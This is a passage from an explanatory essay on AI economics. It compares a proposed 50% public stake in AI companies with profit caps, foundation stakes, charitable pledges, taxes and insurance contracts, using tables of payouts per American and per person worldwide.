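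Owning half of every large AI company also raises a problem with competition. If OpenAI cuts its prices to win customers from Anthropic, an ordinary OpenAI shareholder may gain, but the fund, with equal stakes in both, would lose. The bill directs the fund to promote fair competition and forbids it from using its votes to coordinate rivals, but its income would still be higher if they competed less. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* also warns that government directors would slow new products.

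Worries about political use of shareholder votes go back to the 1930s. According to the Hoover Institution, the original Social Security Act planned for large reserves, and policymakers debated investing them in company shares and bonds. Business groups objected, as did Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who supported Social Security but thought such a portfolio would give Washington too much power. Congress restricted the reserves to government debt.

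An independent board with financial expertise decides how to invest Canada's public pension fund, which holds more than C$700 billion. The federal government cannot change the law governing the fund without broad agreement from the provinces. An American AI fund would be much easier to change, because one ordinary act of Congress could alter its goals or replace its managers.

Besides a well-run investment, supporters of the Sanders bill want elected officials to be able to stop companies from harming workers or the public. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect a voluntary deal to produce a fund with no votes. Such a fund would be safer from political interference but would give the public no say. Congress could pursue the two aims separately by giving the fund non-voting shares and passing ordinary laws about safety and employment. Those laws would apply equally to companies in which the public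 owned no shares.

### One industry and one country

The Sanders fund would initially hold shares only in AI companies, though these would include chip makers, data centres and robotics firms. OpenAI's proposal allows for a broader mix of investments. Like the OpenAI Foundation's stake, a concentrated fund insures people against job losses only if the companies in it keep the profits. The commissioners could diversify by selling some shares, but each sale would reduce the votes that Sanders wants them to use.

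The bill promises "every man, woman and child in the United States" a decent standard of living. It justifies the levy on the grounds that AI companies used the collective knowledge of humanity, but most people live outside the United States. If the whole $350 billion were divided equally among the world's population, each person would receive about $43 a year.

Foreign shareholders would also help pay for the fund. If they own a fifth of the companies' shares, the levy would take $1.4 trillion from them, including Norwegian and Canadian pension money. Some of their governments might retaliate against American investors.

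Congress answers to American voters, so an equal payment to everyone on Earth is unlikely, but a smaller transfer might be possible. Giving a tenth of the payout to the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty would cost each American about $100 a year and provide around $44 per recipient. None of the American proposals includes such a payment. Anthropic writes that its framework's principles are "intended to be global", but its detailed measures are for the United States. The Windfall Clause comes closer to sharing the gains globally, because its distributor could spend the money anywhere.

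### Public opinion and the bill's prospects

Schena reports that about seven in ten Americans surveyed in June 2026 agreed that the government should require AI companies to transfer half their stock to a sovereign wealth fund. His article does not give the sample size or name the pollster. Support for a large benefit at someone else's expense tends to fall once people hear the objections, and many respondents who agreed probably own some of the affected shares through a retirement account.

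In August, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) wrote in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that public co-ownership of AI "now commands bipartisan consensus". That consensus covers only the general idea. Trump has discussed small voluntary stakes, while Sanders wants a compulsory 50% stake with voting rights.

Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced the bill, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. The bill, S. 4825 in the official record of the U.S. Senate, will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If it lapses, Sanders will have to introduce it again.

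## The same gains under each arrangement

The table shows how much would go to a charity or the public under five arrangements if an AI company's equity turned out to be worth $100 billion, $1 trillion or $10 trillion. The $272 billion limit comes from Matt Levine's guess about OpenAI's old profit caps. The OpenAI Foundation received 26 per cent when those caps ended, Anthropic counts about 20 per cent of its shares as dedicated to the public good, and the Sanders bill would take 50 per cent.

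| Arrangement | $100 billion company | $1 trillion company | $10 trillion company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares only | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Investors capped at $272 billion in total | $0 | $728 billion | $9,728 billion |
| 26% foundation stake | $26 billion | $260 billion | $2,600 billion |
| 20% charitable pledge | $20 billion | $200 billion | $2,000 billion |
| 50% public stake | $50 billion | $500 billion | $5,000 billion |

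These figures assume that the company is worth the same under every arrangement and that everyone keeps their promises. They exclude tax, warrants and dilution, and treat the public stake as free. If a government instead bought half the company at a $1 trillion valuation, it would pay $500 billion and gain $4.5 trillion when the value reached $10 trillion.

The last three rows differ only in their percentages, so the 50 per cent stake is always worth two and a half times the 20 per cent pledge. Under the cap, the nonprofit receives nothing at $100 billion, but at $10 trillion it receives almost twice as much as the public stake would yield. The cap yields more than the pledge above $340 billion, more than the foundation stake above $368 billion and more than the public stake above $544 billion. If OpenAI's caps ended close to $272 billion, the company once promised its nonprofit a larger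 share of a very large windfall than Sanders now wants to take for the public.

Levine's guess matters a lot for the middle column but very little for the last. If the caps ended at $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get nothing from a $1 trillion company but would still get $9 trillion from a $10 trillion one.

For the percentage claims, the size of the company can matter more than the size of the stake. A fifth of a $10 trillion company is worth four times as much as half of a $1 trillion company. A charity could sensibly accept 20 per cent instead of 50 if the smaller claim made the company more than two and a half times as valuable, though companies have a reason to exaggerate that effect.

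### Dollars per person

At a 5 per cent payout, half of a $10 trillion company yields $250 billion a year. That is about $735 for each of 340 million Americans, or about $30 for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. The next table repeats this calculation for the other arrangements, assuming each recipient could hold its part as an investment fund.

| Arrangement | Per American, $1 trillion company | Per American, $10 trillion company | Per person worldwide, $10 trillion company |
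|---|---|---|---|
| Investors capped at $272 billion | $107 | $1,431 | $59 |
| 26% foundation stake | $38 | $382 | $16 |
| 20% charitable pledge | $29 | $294 | $12 |
| 50% public stake | $74 | $735 | $30 |

None of these sums would replace a wage. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimate that paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion annually. A fund that paid out 5 per cent a year would need about $102 trillion to cover this. If the fund owned half of each AI company, the companies together would have to be worth $204 trillion, about twenty times the value of the largest company in the table.

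The larger the public's share of AI profits, the less productive AI has to be to fund a basic income. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculates the productivity needed to fund one worth 11 per cent of GDP, or roughly $10,000 per American today. If the public receives 15 per cent of AI profits, AI has to be five or six times as productive as existing automation. If the public receives about 33 per cent, roughly half that productivity is enough.

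The payout rate also changes the amounts. At Norway's rate of 3 per cent, a fund holding half of a $10 trillion company would pay each American $441 a year. If the fund could spend only dividends worth 1 per cent of its value, each person would get $147. A 10 per cent payout would start at $1,471, but the payments would shrink. If the shares returned 4.5 per cent a year after inflation, as Norway's fund has, this fund would lose about 5.5 per cent of its value each year, and after 17 years it would be paying less than a fund that had spent 3 per cent all along.

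Five companies worth $10 trillion each would multiply every payment by five, so the 50 per cent stake would bring each American about $3,700 a year. But if several companies share the same $10 trillion, the effect depends on the arrangement. A levy on every company yields $5 trillion however many there are. If each company had its own $272 billion cap, a single giant would owe nonprofits $9.73 trillion, ten companies worth $1 trillion each would owe $7.28 trillion, and forty companies worth $250 billion each would owe nothing. This supports Altman's argument that caps suited a world with one dominant company. A foundation with a 26 per cent stake in one company would have $2.6 trillion if that company were the single giant, but $260 billion if it were one of the ten.

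New funding rounds dilute the percentage stakes. Four rounds as large, relative to the company, as OpenAI's $122 billion round would cut a 50 per cent stake to 27 per cent. The payment from a $10 trillion company would then fall from $735 to $397, unless the levy also applied to the new shares, as it would under the Sanders bill.

Under the caps, the amount the nonprofit loses depends on how much the new investors may receive. Suppose the company raised another $200 billion and promised those investors up to ten times their money. The nonprofit's share would fall to $7.73 trillion if the company were worth $10 trillion, and to zero if it were worth $1 trillion.

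### Who receives the money, and when

| Arrangement | Who benefits | Who chooses them | Who could end the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares only | Shareholders | Nobody; every share pays the same | Nobody, unless the owners sell |
| Capped investors | Causes the nonprofit supports | The nonprofit's board | The investors and that board, if they agree |
| Foundation stake | Causes the foundation supports | The foundation's board | That board, by selling or exchanging its shares |
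| Charitable pledge | Causes the donors support | Founders, employees and the company's board | Any donor who has not yet given the shares away |
| Public stake | Mainly Americans | Congress | Congress |

Equal payments would reach people who own almost no shares. If the company's shareholders resembled Amazon's, the poorer half of Americans would own about $60 billion of a $10 trillion company. If a 50 per cent public stake paid everyone equally, they would receive the income from $2.5 trillion of shares.

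A foundation can more easily help people in other countries. Spending five per cent of a $2.6 trillion stake each year would provide $130 billion, enough to give each American $382 or each of the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty about $162. The $162 payments would probably do far more good, because each would add at least a seventh to the income of someone who lives on less than $3 a day. A foundation's board could approve such payments at a single meeting, but it could also spend the money on something much less useful.

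A foundation or government that owns shares receives part of the first dividend, whereas a nonprofit that is owed everything above a cap must wait until investors have received their $272 billion. If a $10 trillion company paid out 5 per cent of its value each year, the wait would be less than seven months. At a $1 trillion company it would be almost five and a half years, during which the nonprofit would have no money from this claim to help people who lost their jobs. Donors can take even longer. If an Anthropic founder waits forty years to fulfil the 80 per cent pledge, the money will do little for workers whom AI displaces in the next ten.

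### How much a promise is worth

The nonprofit would have received the $9.73 trillion in the first table only if the profit cap had survived, and OpenAI's caps lasted six years. Suppose a company takes 15 years to reach $10 trillion, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that its investors and the nonprofit's board end the cap. The cap then has about a one-in-five chance of surviving, so the nonprofit's claim is worth about $2 trillion on average. A 26 per cent stake that nobody can cancel is worth more, at $2.6 trillion. If the yearly risk is only 5 per cent, the capped claim is worth about $4.5 trillion, well above the value of the stake. The two are equal at a yearly risk of about 8.4 per cent.

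This calculation counts a cancelled claim as worthless, but even a claim that is unlikely to survive can be useful in negotiations. OpenAI's nonprofit, for example, got its 26 per cent stake in exchange for giving up the profit caps.

The risk of cancellation probably also grows with the company, so it is highest when the caps keep the most money from investors. At $100 billion, investors would gain nothing immediately by ending the caps. At $10 trillion, they would gain almost the whole $9.73 trillion and could afford to spend heavily on lawyers and lobbying.

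The pledge is the easiest of the claims to undo, because a founder can drop it without anyone's consent. A public stake is safer, but how much safer is debatable. Dynan and colleagues expect larger political and legal obstacles to selling public shares than to changing a tax rate. But an ordinary act of Congress could order a fund to sell, and Sweden closed its union-run funds within about a decade.

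### If the company fails

Every claim in the table is a claim on equity, so all of them would be worthless if the company failed. A foundation that received its shares for free would lose only its expected gains. A government that bought its shares would also lose taxpayers' money, and it might face pressure to spend more on a rescue. Kimball (2026) warns in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that public ownership would give the government an incentive to keep the companies from failing. A $100 billion rescue would cost each American about $294, as much as a 50% stake in a $1 trillion company would pay each of them in four years.

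The companies may welcome that incentive. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to become profitable. If so, the public would be insuring the companies as well as receiving insurance itself.

Spreading a stake over rival companies makes it safer. Suppose ten companies have equal chances of becoming the only winner, which will be worth $10 trillion. A 50 per cent stake in one company has a 90 per cent chance of paying nothing. A 5 per cent stake in all ten has the same average value and is certain to pay each American about $74 a year. OpenAI executives' proposal for 5 per cent stakes in all the leading companies would therefore give the public a small but fairly dependable claim.

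### Shares, taxes and cash payments as insurance

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, called direct payments to Americans a necessary "insurance policy" against disruption from AI, according to Semafor. Public shareholdings could also provide such insurance because, as Korinek and Lockwood point out, they would tend to pay most when AI is reducing wages and the tax revenue from them.

Dynan and colleagues' estimates suggest that this effect is large. In one scenario, AI makes productivity grow a percentage point a year faster, 6 per cent of workers end up without jobs, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital. After thirty years, federal debt is lower than currently projected by 49 per cent of GDP. If well-paid workers shared in the same extra income, debt would be lower by 94 per cent of GDP.

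The difference arises because the government would collect about 15 per cent of the capital income, compared with 25.9 per cent if workers shared in it. A public stake of about 13 per cent in the companies that earned the income would close the gap, because the fund would receive about $11 of the $85 left after tax from every $100. That stake would be larger than the 5 per cent under discussion in Washington but far smaller than Sanders's 50 per cent.

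Shares also offer some protection against tax avoidance. If a company saves $10 in tax by moving profit abroad, the tax authority loses $10, but a fund that owns half the company gains $5.

Taxing owners and paying everyone cash can produce much the same incomes as giving everyone capital. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) reach this conclusion in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* for an economy in which AI can do all essential work. But they expect people's own capital to be the more reliable source of income, because it grows automatically with the economy. A cash payment keeps up only if the law raises it, and owners would have reason to lobby against increases. If the economy grew by 10 per cent a year, a payment fixed at $735 would lose about 85 per cent of its value relative to average incomes in twenty years.

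People could keep this protection only if they could not sell the capital. Half of a $10 trillion company is worth about $14,700 per American, and many people with debts or sick relatives would sensibly take the cash. Richer investors would buy their shares, and ownership would soon be as concentrated as before. But Dynan and colleagues note that strict limits on individual accounts also have a drawback, because people may not feel they own something they can't control. Part of the appeal of shares is that people might regard the income as earned.

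The public's gains also depend on which companies it owns. Growiec and colleagues expect computing hardware and robots to become the scarce resource, because AI software can quickly spread to whatever hardware is available. Owners of the hardware would then receive most of the income. In that case, a fund that held only developers of AI models would miss most of that income, and a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would insure workers less well than the Sanders levy, which also covers hardware companies.

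A tax on tokens would have the same weakness and a more immediate one. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites Dave Friedman, a critic of such taxes, who argues that the price per token has been falling about two-hundred-fold a year. At that rate, a fixed tax of one cent on tokens that cost a dollar would still be one cent a year later, when the same tokens cost half a cent.

Workers could in principle insure themselves by buying AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), which AI agents wrote to Chen's specification, models a sudden breakthrough. In the main example, total consumption rises by half, but a typical household's falls by a quarter. Dividends from AI shares rise to 3.2 times their earlier level. A household that spent $50,000 a year would lose $12,500. For the rise in dividends to cover that loss, the household would have needed extra AI shares that paid about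 $5,700 a year before the breakthrough. At a 1 per cent dividend yield, those shares would have cost about $570,000.

Few people who depend on a wage could afford that. They also cannot buy founders' stakes, most shares in private companies, or shares in companies that do not exist yet. A government can acquire those shares through a levy, which is one advantage of a public stake over private saving.

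Chen's model also gives a reason for taxing later. Taxes and transfers waste some money, but if AI makes the economy many times larger, a government can afford the waste. Giving every American $15,000 while losing half of the revenue would require $10.2 trillion in taxes, which is 34 per cent of a $30 trillion economy but 3.4 per cent of a $300 trillion one. If growth is that fast, a country that failed to secure a stake early could still support everyone, if its government was still able and willing to collect the tax.

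*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) describes the worry that governments support their citizens partly because the economy needs workers, who can strike. With a basic income, citizens would have only their votes to protect them. A public fund would also give the state a vote as a shareholder, and it would collect dividends wherever the company moved.

Trammell and Ho also give the best reply, which is that rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, including the elderly and the disabled. This is only partly reassuring, because pensions have political support that payments to permanently displaced workers might lack. Retired people vote in large numbers, and most workers expect to retire one day.

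Dynan and colleagues suggest acting now on a small scale, for example with modest public purchases of shares that the government could expand later. They also suggest a law under which purchases begin automatically if capital's share of income passes a set level. But AI shares would probably have become much more expensive long before the statistics showed the change.

Overcoming Bias' *Robots took most jobs insurance*, by the economist Robin Hanson, avoids this problem by having people buy the insurance beforehand. A seller would split each unit of a broad index fund into two claims. The first becomes the whole unit if machines take most jobs before a certain date, and otherwise the second does. If investors put the chance at 5 per cent, a worker could buy the first claim on $100 of the fund for about $5. Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1 per cent yearly risk would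 cost about $300 a year. Nobody would have to guess which AI company will win, and an employer or city could buy the claims for people who can't afford them.

Whether the insurance pays then depends on how the contract defines the event. In Hanson's example, it pays only if the share of people working or looking for work falls below 10 per cent within ten years. If that share fell from about 62 per cent today to 20 per cent, tens of millions of people would have lost their livelihoods, but the insurance would pay nothing.
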